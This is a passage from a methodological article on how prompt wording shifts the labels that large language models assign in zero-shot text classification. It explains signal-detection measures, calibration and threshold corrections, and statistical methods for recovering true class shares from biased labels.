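| Macro-F1 | 0.54 → 0.365 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Precision (positive class) | 0.56 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.57 |

The criterion moved towards "present" by 1.21 for Openness and 0.47 for Agreeableness, even though their predicted positive rates rose by similar amounts, 20 and 18 points respectively. The rate for Openness started much closer to 100%, where the criterion has to move further to change the labels of the same number of texts.

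On Agreeableness, the threshold moved and discrimination (d′) rose slightly, but both d′ values are small. A d′ of 0.25 means that if Llama compared a random agreeable student with a random disagreeable one, it would find more evidence of agreeableness in the agreeable student about 57% of the time.

On Openness, J falls from 0.14 to 0.01 with the enriched prompt, so the labels carry almost no information. Most of that drop comes from the shift in the criterion. If d′ had stayed at 0.47 while the criterion moved to −1.97, J would still have fallen to 0.03.

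### How far to trust these values

The published recalls are rounded to two decimals, and near 0 or 1 a tiny difference in recall makes a large difference in *z*. For Openness with the enriched prompt, the rounded recalls alone would allow a d′ anywhere from 0 to 0.36. But only three sets of whole-number counts fit the published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 together, and all three give a d′ of 0.17 or 0.18. Sampling error leaves more uncertainty than rounding does. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about −0.04 to 0.40, so the true value could be zero.

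For Agreeableness, the rise in d′ is between 0.08 and 0.18 after allowing for rounding, so rounding alone cannot explain it. The sampling error of the rise is about 0.07 if the two sets of labels are treated as independent, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive but not firm.

A recall of exactly 1 makes *z* infinite. The usual correction, which Laubrock used for the criterion, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of texts in each class. The result is finite but may be unreliable. With the enriched prompt, Llama called only 15 essays "absent" for Neuroticism, 14 of them correctly. The corrected d′ is 0.76, apparently the best value of all, but two more mistakes would have cut it to 0.50.

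The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but Cacioli found that the ratio of their widths ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 on factual questions. With a ratio of 0.8, moving the threshold alone would have lowered Llama's d′ for Openness from 0.47 to about 0.2, which is almost exactly the drop observed. So the descriptors may not have harmed Llama's discrimination on Openness. With the same ratio, d′ for Agreeableness would have fallen from 0.13 to 0.04, but it rose, so unequal widths can't explain that change.

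Researchers can measure how well a model separates positive from negative texts by using its log-odds instead of its yes-or-no answers. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one. It depends only on how the texts are ranked, so moving the threshold doesn't change it. Laubrock converted AUC to d′ by multiplying z(AUC) by the square root of 2. In 23 of his 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the answers alone would have shown very little.

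His results also show that prompt changes mostly affect the criterion. Raising the stated share of AI texts moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not move because the model was already giving nearly every text the same label, so a shift of zero can mean that the labels had no room to change. In the 14 comparisons where the labels had room to change in both directions, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ did so only three times.

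### Why the usual scores miss it

In the table for Llama, the labels moved towards "present" on both Agreeableness and Openness, but accuracy, macro-F1 and precision all rose on Agreeableness and fell on Openness.

Giving more "present" labels does not fully explain the 3.7-point gain in accuracy on Agreeableness. About 51% of the essays that Llama had labelled "absent" with the minimal prompt were by agreeable students, so switching the same number of those labels to "present" at random would have raised accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

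Macro-F1 changes when a class almost disappears from the labels, as happened with Openness, but it is less useful for detecting moderate shifts. When Kim and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to look for contradictions, it found many more of them and its recall for entailments fell from 0.87 to 0.78, but macro-F1 barely changed, from 0.860 to 0.864.

For studies that report neither recall nor label shares, Harbison and Goel suggest comparing the correlation between predicted and true labels with Cohen's kappa. For yes-or-no labels, the two measures are equal when the predicted positive rate matches the prevalence, and they differ more as the rates diverge. In their masking test on the essays, GPT-5.4-mini's kappa for Openness rose from 0.124 to 0.145 while the correlation fell slightly. They attribute the rise to a change in label shares rather than better recognition of the trait.

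### How many labelled texts are enough?

To estimate a recall *r* within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

**1.96² × r × (1 − r) / 0.05²**

labelled texts from that class. The last two columns show the size of random sample that would contain enough positive texts on average.

| Positive recall | Positive texts needed | Random sample, 50% positive | Random sample, 10% positive |
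|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 385 | 770 | 3,850 |
| 0.7 | 323 | 646 | 3,230 |
| 0.9 | 139 | 278 | 1,390 |

The recall is unknown in advance, so 385 texts per class is the safe choice. Even then, J is accurate only to within about seven points, because it combines the errors of two recalls. MyPersonality has far fewer texts per class, with 134 agreeable users and 116 others, so the recalls of 0.60 and 0.62 in the personality study's most balanced result are each uncertain by eight or nine points.

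Comparing two prompts can take much less labelling, because texts that get the same label from both cannot affect the comparison. In the example with 500 texts, coders would need to read only the 90 that flipped. Suppose 40 of the 70 flips to "present" were correct, and 12 of the 20 flips to "absent". The enriched prompt then gained 52 correct labels and lost 38, which raises accuracy by 2.8 points. The net increase of 50 "present" labels consists of 32 more true positives and 18 more false positives. These counts show whether the shift improved the labels, but they don't give either prompt's recall. The coders should not know which prompt produced which label.

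## Can the shift be removed from individual labels?

If the model gives a probability for each label, a researcher can correct a harmful shift in individual labels by moving the decision threshold, without changing the prompt. If the model returns only text, the researcher has to change the prompt or combine several answers. Moving the threshold can bring the label shares close to the true shares if the researcher roughly knows them, but it can't make the prompt better at separating the two classes.

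### Four ways to choose a cut-off

A model that compares label probabilities answers "present" when the log-odds of that label are above zero. Guo and Yuan (2026) explain in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that the standard corrections all replace zero with another cut-off, *c*:

**answer "present" if ln [P(present) / P(absent)] > c**

Contextual calibration, which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Calibrate Before Use*, takes the cut-off from an input with no content, such as "N/A":

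**c = ln [P(present | neutral input) / P(absent | neutral input)]**

This correction needs one extra model run for each neutral input and no other texts. It assumes that the prompt shifts neutral inputs and real texts towards a label by the same amount. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, so after the correction a review must score above 61.8%, instead of 50%, to be labelled positive.

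Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, used random words from the task's own texts instead. Their domain-context calibration averages the probabilities over 20 strings of such words, each as long as a typical text:

**c = ln [average P(present | random words) / average P(absent | random words)]**

It needs unlabelled texts, and it assumes that scrambled words keep the influence of the topic but give no real evidence for either label.

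Batch calibration, from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, uses the real texts. With two labels, the cut-off is the average log-odds of the *n* texts in the batch:

**c = (log-odds of text 1 + … + log-odds of text n) / n**

Batch calibration needs no extra runs, but it assumes that the average text lies on the boundary between the classes. If an enriched prompt raises every text's log-odds by the same amount, the average rises by that amount too, so batch calibration cancels the shift exactly.

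Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, proposed prior matching. It multiplies the probability of "present" by a weight α, rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, and searches for the α that gives the desired average:

**average of [α P(present) / (α P(present) + P(absent))] = assumed true share of "present"**

The cut-off is then −ln α. Liusie and colleagues also derived a shortcut that needs no texts. It divides each label's probability by the probability of its label word after an empty input. With two equally common classes, this word-prior reweighting is the same as contextual calibration with an empty input. If some classes are more common than others, the method also multiplies each label's weight by its true share.

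In this invented example, a model gives ten texts the following log-odds of "present", with the three truly positive texts in bold:

**4.0**, **3.2**, 2.6, **2.2**, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4, −0.2, −0.8

The model assigns "present" a probability of 73% when the input is "N/A" and an average of 80% when the input is random words from the task. When the input is empty, it assigns 30% to the word for "present", 10% to the word for "absent", and the rest to other words.

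| Method | Cut-off | Labelled "present" | False positives | Missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Contextual calibration | 1.0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 70% |
| Word prior, equal classes | 1.1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 70% |
| Domain-context calibration | 1.4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Batch calibration | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Prior matching to 50% | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
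| Word prior, 30% positive | 1.9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Prior matching to 30% | 2.7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

Prior matching to 30% labels only two of the ten texts "present" because it matches the average probability, not the number of labels.

These formulas are simplest when each label is a single token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version for longer labels that adjusts each label's probability for its length before dividing it by the probability from neutral inputs. Guo and Yuan scored whole labels with an adjustment for length in 15 cases where a model had given nearly every text the same label, but this fixed none of them.

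### Why equal classes are a risky assumption

In the Pandora data that Di Cursi and colleagues used, 17.7% of the texts count as conscientious. If a correction forces half the labels to be "present", at least 32% of the 14,221 texts, or about 4,600, must be false positives. Even a model that ranked the texts perfectly would then be 68% accurate, compared with 82% for always answering "absent".

Prior matching avoids this if the researcher enters 17.7% instead of 50%. Batch calibration has no such setting, but the researcher can get a similar result by labelling the top 17.7% of scores "present". Both methods need an accurate estimate of the true share, and getting one from biased labels is a separate problem. Assuming equal classes is reasonable on Essays, because the dataset's makers split the students at the median score.

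Small batches can be lopsided even when the full dataset is not. Ten random texts from a dataset split evenly between two classes will include at least seven of one class about a third of the time. Zhou and colleagues report strong results with only about ten unlabelled texts, and their method can reduce this problem by updating the average as more texts arrive.

### What the original tests found

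The table shows the average scores, in percent, from the three 2023 papers. The last column covers batch calibration for PaLM 2 and prior matching for FLAN-T5, both of which use the full set of texts.

| Task and measure | Model | No correction | Neutral input | Random words | Full set of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 language tasks, accuracy | PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| 13 language tasks, accuracy | PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |
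| Hate, irony and offence in tweets, macro-F1 | GPT-J | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 | n/a |
| Hate, irony and offence in tweets, macro-F1 | GPT-3 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 | n/a |
| Film reviews, accuracy | FLAN-T5 large | 78.8 | 89.1 | n/a | 90.9 |
| Relation between two sentences, accuracy | FLAN-T5 large | 45.2 | 75.2 | n/a | 78.5 |

The tweet results and those for FLAN-T5 are zero-shot, while the PaLM 2 prompts included worked examples.

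Calibrating with neutral inputs sometimes made the labels much less accurate. When the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 81% to 57%. One reason, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that replacing both the question and the sentence with "N/A" makes the two look like a match, so the supposedly neutral input favours one label.

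A neutral input can also fail to reveal a bias that comes from the topic. Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J gave "hate" and "neutral" about equal probabilities when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the random words came from a hate-speech dataset. Personality essays could have a similar effect if the vocabulary of student life makes a model more likely to assign labels such as worry or curiosity.

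Liusie and colleagues tested each task with six prompts and many pairs of label words. On product reviews, reweighting with an empty input reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across these settings from 13.8 points to 1.8, and prior matching reduced it to 0.8. But the model, FLAN-T5, was trained partly on similar tasks, so it may have ranked the reviews unusually well.

Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran a much broader test in *Beyond Performance*, with ten models and 279 tasks. They measured imbalance between classes as the standard deviation of the recalls divided by overall accuracy. Prompts A and B from the invented example in the first section, with recalls of 50% and 90%, would each score 0.29. The real models scored at least 0.6 with zero or two examples in the prompt. Contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the imbalance substantially worse in models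 trained to follow instructions. Calibrating with random words from the task helped in many settings, but mostly failed for those models once the prompt contained eight or more examples.

### Tests on newer models

Guo and Yuan tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The prompts in this comparison contained worked examples, usually eight. The labels ranged from "positive" and "negative" to arbitrary pairs such as "circle" and "square". In 45 combinations of model and label pair, the model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label, although the true classes were evenly split.

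Batch calibration brought the label shares back near balance in all 45 cases, while contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each did so in 16. Contextual calibration worked more often on the two ordinary models (10 of 19 cases) than on the diffusion models (6 of 26).

Guo and Yuan also found a warning sign that contextual calibration will fail. Among the most lopsided cases, they compared the log-odds for neutral inputs with the average log-odds for real texts. When the first was less than 55% of the second, contextual calibration failed in all 18 attempts, because the neutral input had picked up too little of the shift.

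Batch calibration's perfect record partly reflects the test data, which were evenly split, as the method assumes. But an even split doesn't guarantee success. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested whether models could detect faults in computer logs, using four datasets with equal numbers of normal and faulty cases. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently improved the balance of the labels. One possible reason is that a few extreme scores can distort an average. If nine texts have log-odds of 1 and one has −20, the average is −1.1, and batch calibration still labels nine of the ten "present".

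*Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that prompts do more than add a constant shift. It tested Llama 2 70B on seven datasets, with more than 30 prompts for each. Contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 53.3% to between 54.7% and 56.3%, depending on the neutral input. But accuracy still varied about as much across prompts, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points before calibration and 9.1 to 9.5 after. If the prompts had differed only by a constant shift that the neutral input captured, calibration would have made their results identical.

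In another method, Qian and colleagues add placeholder tokens after the prompt and read the label probabilities at those later positions. It raised the model's average accuracy to 67.5% and lowered the standard deviation to 6.0 points. But when Pecher and colleagues added placeholders to prompts for newer Llama models, accuracy often fell, in one case from 83% to 51% on film reviews.

### Fitting the threshold to labelled texts

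A researcher with a labelled sample can try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the best results. This requires no assumptions about class shares or neutral inputs, but the sample must resemble the texts that the model will label later, and the researcher needs a second labelled sample to check the result.

Zhao and colleagues found that, with one film-review prompt, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 50%. Raising the threshold to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model already ranked the reviews well, so the threshold was the main problem.

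A fitted threshold is sometimes only slightly better than an unsupervised one. On film reviews, FLAN-T5 large reached 91.2% accuracy with the best possible thresholds and 90.9% with prior matching. The gap was wider when the smaller FLAN-T5 base judged whether two questions had the same meaning, at 65.3% against 58.5%.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two approaches by using labelled texts to fit the strength of batch calibration, γ:

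**c = γ × average log-odds**

A γ of 0 makes no correction, and a γ of 1 is ordinary batch calibration. In the ten-text example, a γ of 1.3 would give a cut-off of 1.95, which finds all three positive texts and adds one false positive. On PaLM 2-S, fitting γ raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. Accuracy rose by 9 points on one task but fell by one or two points on several others, so a value that works on the labelled sample can be slightly worse on new texts.

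### When a positive bias is worth having

The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so it may not be the most accurate one. In the ten-text example, thresholds of 2.0 and 2.7 are both 90% accurate, but the lower one produces one false positive and the higher one misses one positive text.

Answering "present" risks a false alarm if the text is negative, while answering "absent" risks a miss if it is positive. The expected cost of each answer is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of that mistake. "Present" is therefore the cheaper answer when

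**P(present) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)**

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a text is a 10% probability that it is positive, so the model should flag many texts that are probably negative.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 medical abstracts for a rare side effect that 100 of them report, and a person reads every abstract it flags.

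| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Positive recall | 80% | 95% |
| Negative recall | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms | 90 | 270 |
| Missed reports | 20 | 5 |
| Predicted positive rate | 17% | 36.5% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 190 | 295 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 490 | 370 |

The lenient threshold has a positive bias of 26.5 percentage points, but it is the better choice for screening if a miss is worse than 12 false alarms. Correcting the bias would then make the screening worse. The same threshold would be a poor choice for estimating how often abstracts report the side effect.

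The cost formula works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 10% of the texts it scores at 10% are truly positive. This accuracy and the removal of a preference for a label are both called calibration, but they are different. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) address the first kind in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They trained a small program to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct, based on how the model did on labelled examples in its prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.2% to 4.5%.

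Their program doesn't remove a shift in the positive rate, because it multiplies all the label scores by the same positive factor, which leaves the top label unchanged. For example, it might lower the confidence in a "present" label from 95% to 60%, but the text would still be labelled "present". A researcher with enough labelled texts doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose a cut-off. They can add up the errors at each cut-off, weighted by how serious each error is, and choose the cut-off with the lowest total.

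### Changing the prompt when only text is available

When a model returns only its answer, the researcher can try to prevent the shift by balancing the descriptors for the two labels. This needs no labelled texts, but it works only if uneven cues caused the shift. Di Cursi and colleagues didn't test a balanced prompt. V Ganesan and colleagues used balanced statements with GPT-3, but its strong preference for low Neuroticism barely weakened.

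The prompt can also include an explicit rule for "absent", such as telling the model to answer 0 unless the text gives clear evidence of the trait. Casanova and colleagues found that narrow toxicity definitions lowered the predicted positive rate, so wording of this kind can move labels in the intended direction, but it may move them too far.

Choo and Hong (2026) ran into this problem with a different labeling tendency in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*. Two models sorted 1,441 comments from users of hospital software by main topic, with an optional second topic. The models often gave no second topic, so Choo and Hong changed the output format to make the models list every relevant topic before choosing the main one.

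| Prompt | Magistral Small, no second topic | Qwen3 30B, no second topic |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic, then optional second topic | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| List all relevant topics first | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| The same, plus instructions for finding links | 19.1% | 0.0% |

Human annotators found only one topic in 17% to 41% of a sample of 150 comments. The new format therefore brought Magistral's results into a plausible range but made Qwen assign a second topic to almost every comment, even one that consisted only of "XAI". The order of the answers may not be the only cause, because the new format also told the models to include any topic with a relevance of at least 2 out of 10. A rule for "absent" could also affect models differently, so a researcher who adds one should test it separately on each model.

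A more flexible remedy is to have the model rate the strength of the evidence from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. The researcher then chooses the cut-off afterwards. This works only if positive texts tend to get higher scores. In Laubrock's pilot, this was true of Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings but not of GPT-5.4-mini's. Derner and colleagues found that descriptors can also shift the scores, so each prompt needs its own cut-off. A cut-off also can't separate texts with the same score, so if a model gives 40 of 100 texts a score of 70, all 40 get the same label.

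### Adding a few labelled examples

Worked examples can show a model the boundary between labels, though the prompt is then no longer zero-shot. Pecher and colleagues conclude that two examples per label reduce sensitivity to wording as effectively as contextual calibration, without requiring access to probabilities. With prompts that contained no instructions, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was 84.8% accurate on film reviews. Its accuracy was 83.4% with calibration, 95.1% with the examples, and 95.0% with both.

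The benefit was much less consistent when the prompt already stated the task. On news topics, adding examples to such prompts changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in all six models, while calibration changed accuracy by −8 to +2.5 points. Both prompts in the personality study state the task, so they resemble this case more closely. Pecher and colleagues also measured accuracy rather than label shares.

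Examples in the prompt can introduce their own skew. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the examples or came near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples were followed by one negative example, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of film reviews negative. Using equal numbers of each label did not remove the skew, because two negative examples at the end also pulled the answers towards "negative".

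The content of the examples also affects the labels. When Choo and Hong moved from a minimal to a full set of examples, the share of technology comments that Magistral assigned to "interface and features" rose from 28% to 53%. They had no reference labels for this test, so it is unclear whether the larger share was more accurate.

Choosing different examples for each text may work better than using a fixed set. In the study of computer logs, Patel and colleagues gave the models the three most similar past cases with their correct labels. This reduced the imbalance in the labels and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score from 0.566 to 0.695, but it also raised the estimated cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 cases. The method needs a collection of labelled cases, and near-duplicates in that collection could make the results look better than they would be on new logs.

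A researcher can also lightly retrain an open model with as few as 16 labelled examples. Reif and Schwartz tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, and it improved accuracy far more than contextual or domain-context calibration did. It also reduced the imbalance between classes, though a considerable gap remained.

### Voting over several prompts

A researcher can label each text with several prompts and keep the majority label. This helps if the prompts make different mistakes, but not if they share a bias. If five prompts each wrongly label a negative text "present" 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority label will be wrong 16% of the time. If each prompt is wrong 70% of the time, which was Llama's false-positive rate for Openness with the minimal prompt, the majority label will be wrong 84% of the time. Real prompts share many of their errors, so voting would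 change the result less in both cases.

Five paraphrases of one enriched prompt are a poor choice for a majority vote because they all contain the same descriptors. A better set would include prompts that lean in opposite directions, such as one that asks for evidence of the trait and one that asks for evidence against it. An unbalanced mix of these prompts could still shift the majority label.

Qian and colleagues tested a related method, a vote over three answers to the same prompt. With Llama 2 70B, average accuracy was 45.6% with voting and 46.7% with a single answer. This is weak evidence about voting over different prompts, because repeated answers to one prompt share any shift caused by its wording.

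### What a new threshold can't restore

Moving a threshold doesn't change the ranking of the texts, so if a prompt has mixed positive and negative texts together in that ranking, no threshold can separate them. Guo and Yuan found this in 9 of their 45 lopsided cases. Batch calibration balanced the label shares in those cases, but accuracy did not recover because the remaining differences between scores carried no information about the right label.

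The d′ values from the previous section can be used to estimate how much a new threshold could improve Llama's results on Essays. If the evidence in the two classes follows normal distributions of equal width, average recall is highest when the threshold is midway between their means. That maximum equals the proportion of a standard normal distribution below d′/2.

| Trait and prompt | d′ | Average recall, original threshold | Average recall, best threshold |
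|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, minimal | 0.47 | 57% | 59% |
| Openness, enriched | 0.17 | 51% | 53% |
| Agreeableness, minimal | 0.13 | 53% | 53% |
| Agreeableness, enriched | 0.25 | 55% | 55% |

A better threshold could reduce Llama's predicted positive rate for Openness with the enriched prompt from 98% to about 50%, but the labels would still be correct only slightly more often than chance. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for d′ (0.40), average recall would be only 58%. These estimates assume equal widths.

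Researchers should therefore compare how well the prompts rank a labelled sample before correcting either one. On these figures, the minimal prompt is the better starting point for Openness and the enriched prompt is better for Agreeableness, regardless of which has the smaller bias.

A model may still contain the information even when the ranking at its output is poor. A researcher could replace the model's own answer with a classifier trained on its middle layers, like the ones Pecher and colleagues built, but this requires an open model and enough labelled texts to train the classifier.

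## Can the true share of a class be estimated from biased labels?

Some of the threshold corrections require the true share of a class, and many researchers only want to estimate that share or compare it between groups. They can estimate it from biased labels if they also have some hand labels that show how often the model errs in each direction. When the model can barely tell the classes apart, however, nearly all the information in the estimate comes from the hand labels.

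### Why more texts don't remove the bias

Labeling more texts does not remove the bias, which depends on the recall for each class and the true share. With the enriched prompt, Llama labels about 97.5% of the 2,465 student essays positive for Openness, while the true share is 51.6%. The 95% interval around the predicted rate is plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. With a hundred times as many essays, it would narrow to plus or minus 0.06 points but still be centered on about 97.5%.

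Comparing two groups removes part of the problem, because the false alarms that both groups share cancel out. If the recalls are the same in both groups, what remains is

**difference in predicted positive rates = (positive recall + negative recall − 1) × true difference**

The term in brackets is Youden's J. Suppose 60% of arts students and 40% of engineering students are open, and Llama labels both groups with the same recalls as on the essays.

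| | True labels | Minimal prompt | Enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts students labelled open | 60% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Engineering students labelled open | 40% | 75.6% | 97.4% |
| Difference (points) | 20 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Essays per group needed to detect it | about 95 | about 3,500 | about 96,000 |

The last row assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With enough essays, a study would detect that the groups differ, but the estimated difference would still be far too small.

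Errors that differ between groups are worse because they can create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose half of each group is open and positive recall is 0.84 in both, but the vocabulary of arts students raises their false-positive rate from 0.70 to 0.80. The predicted rates are then 82% for arts students and 77% for the other group, and labeling more essays makes this false difference look more certain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can distort a regression if its errors are related to the variables in it.

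### How often does a study's conclusion change?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They call a wrong conclusion "LLM hacking" if it results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

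| Source of labels | False effect found | True effect missed | Effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant effect, and the next two cover hypotheses where they did. The overall risk is half the sum of the three columns.

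Part of this risk comes from treating significance as a yes-or-no verdict. Wrong conclusions were most common when the result with human labels was close to the 5% threshold, where changing a few labels can make the result gain or lose significance. But they also occurred with strong effects. By picking from the models and prompts tested, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and reversed 68% of the real effects.

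Baumann and colleagues also found that a prompt's level of detail explained almost none of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Prompts could still do harm by lowering accuracy, because the analysis controlled for accuracy and so would attribute that harm to accuracy rather than to the prompt. The finding suggests that a more detailed prompt doesn't protect against a wrong conclusion.

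Changing only the prompt can remove a result. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to label papers. With those labels, papers reporting technical advances appeared to receive fewer citations than papers reporting new findings (regression coefficient −0.446). Reversing the order of the options in the prompt shrank the coefficient to −0.071, which is indistinguishable from zero.

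Newer models still have this problem. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) used ten combinations of model and prompt to label whether American legislators' tweets were uncivil, with GPT-5.5 among the models. Republicans appeared more uncivil than Democrats under all ten combinations, and the difference was significant for eight, while the hand labels showed the opposite. The problem was milder on their other two datasets, where the best models came close to the results from hand labels and several others overstated the effect.

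Biased labels sometimes show that an effect exists but misstate its size. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models scored student essays from an education experiment. All eight sets of scores showed the benefit that human scores had shown, but the estimated size of the benefit varied between models. A model's correlation with the human scores did not reliably predict the error in its estimate.

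### Working back from the predicted rate

If the recalls are known, simple algebra recovers the true share. The identity from the first section can be rearranged as

**predicted positive rate = false-positive rate + true share × (positive recall + negative recall − 1)**

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the negative recall. Solving for the true share gives

**true share = (predicted positive rate − false-positive rate) / (positive recall + negative recall − 1)**

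This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper and also called adjusted classify-and-count. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Di Cursi and colleagues report recalls of 0.84 and 0.30 for Llama on Openness with the minimal prompt. The correction therefore gives (0.7722 − 0.70) / 0.14, or 51.6%. With the enriched prompt, the recalls are 0.98 and 0.03, and the correction gives (0.97516 − 0.97) / 0.01, which is also 51.6%. Both results are guaranteed to be correct because the recalls and the predicted rates come from the same essays. In practice a researcher has only estimates of the recalls, so the useful test is to apply the correction with slightly wrong recalls.

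| Error in the recalls | Estimate, minimal prompt | Estimate, enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 52% |
| Positive recall 1 point too high | 48% | 26% |
| Positive recall half a point too low | 53% | 103% |
| Negative recall 1 point too high | 55% | 76% |
| Negative recall half a point too low | 50% | 3% |

With the enriched prompt, an error of half a point can move the estimate from one end of the scale to the other. If either recall is one point too low, the denominator is zero and the estimate is undefined.

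The approximate variance of the corrected share shows where this instability comes from:

**variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + s² × r₁(1 − r₁)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × r₀(1 − r₀)/m₀] / J²**

Here *p* is the predicted positive rate among *n* new texts, *s* is the true share, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the positive and negative recalls, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled texts used to estimate those recalls. Labelling more texts with the model shrinks only the first term. All the terms are divided by J², so halving J makes the variance about four times as large.

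With 10,000 new essays and 385 labelled ones in each class, the minimal prompt would give a 95% interval of about plus or minus 22 points, and the enriched prompt would give one wider than the whole scale. Hand-labelling a random sample of 770 essays would give plus or minus 3.5 points without any model. For Llama on Openness, the correction therefore makes sense only if the recalls come from an earlier project and the new essays have no labels.

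When a class is rare, the third term dominates, so most of the labelled texts should be negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose the mix of positive and negative texts to shorten the interval.

The correction is much more reliable when the classifier is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a labelled set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a J of 0.84. Low estimates are still sensitive to small changes in the measured error rate. If the model called 5% of new pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, but one more mistake among the 94 dissimilar pairs would have made it 0.9%. If the model called fewer than 3.2% similar, the estimate would be negative, and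 the study sets such values to zero.

The correction did worse in two other studies. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the negative recall for one set of films depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of automated agents and flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. With no positive labels to adjust, the formula can't return a rate above zero.

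### The recalls may not carry over

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the recalls are the same on the new texts as on the labelled ones. Llama's results show that this assumption can fail badly. With the same minimal prompt and trait, its positive recall on the Facebook profiles in MyPersonality was 0.61 and its negative recall 0.53. J was 0.14, as on the essays, but the false-positive rate was 0.47 instead of 0.70.

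Llama labelled about 57% of those users open. Correcting this figure with the recalls from the essays gives (0.57 − 0.70) / 0.14, or about −93%. The recalls from the profiles themselves give the true figure, about 71%. A researcher would notice that a negative share is impossible, but a smaller change in the recalls could produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this risk where one model grades the answers of two others. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of recalls for both could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In simulations with a low J, a large enough mismatch made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model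 being compared before sharing any recalls. For text labels, that means estimating J separately for each group of writers.

### Subtracting the error measured on a random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by drawing its hand-labelled texts at random from the collection under study. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid intervals for means, regression coefficients and other quantities, whatever model made the predictions. For the share of a class, the formula is

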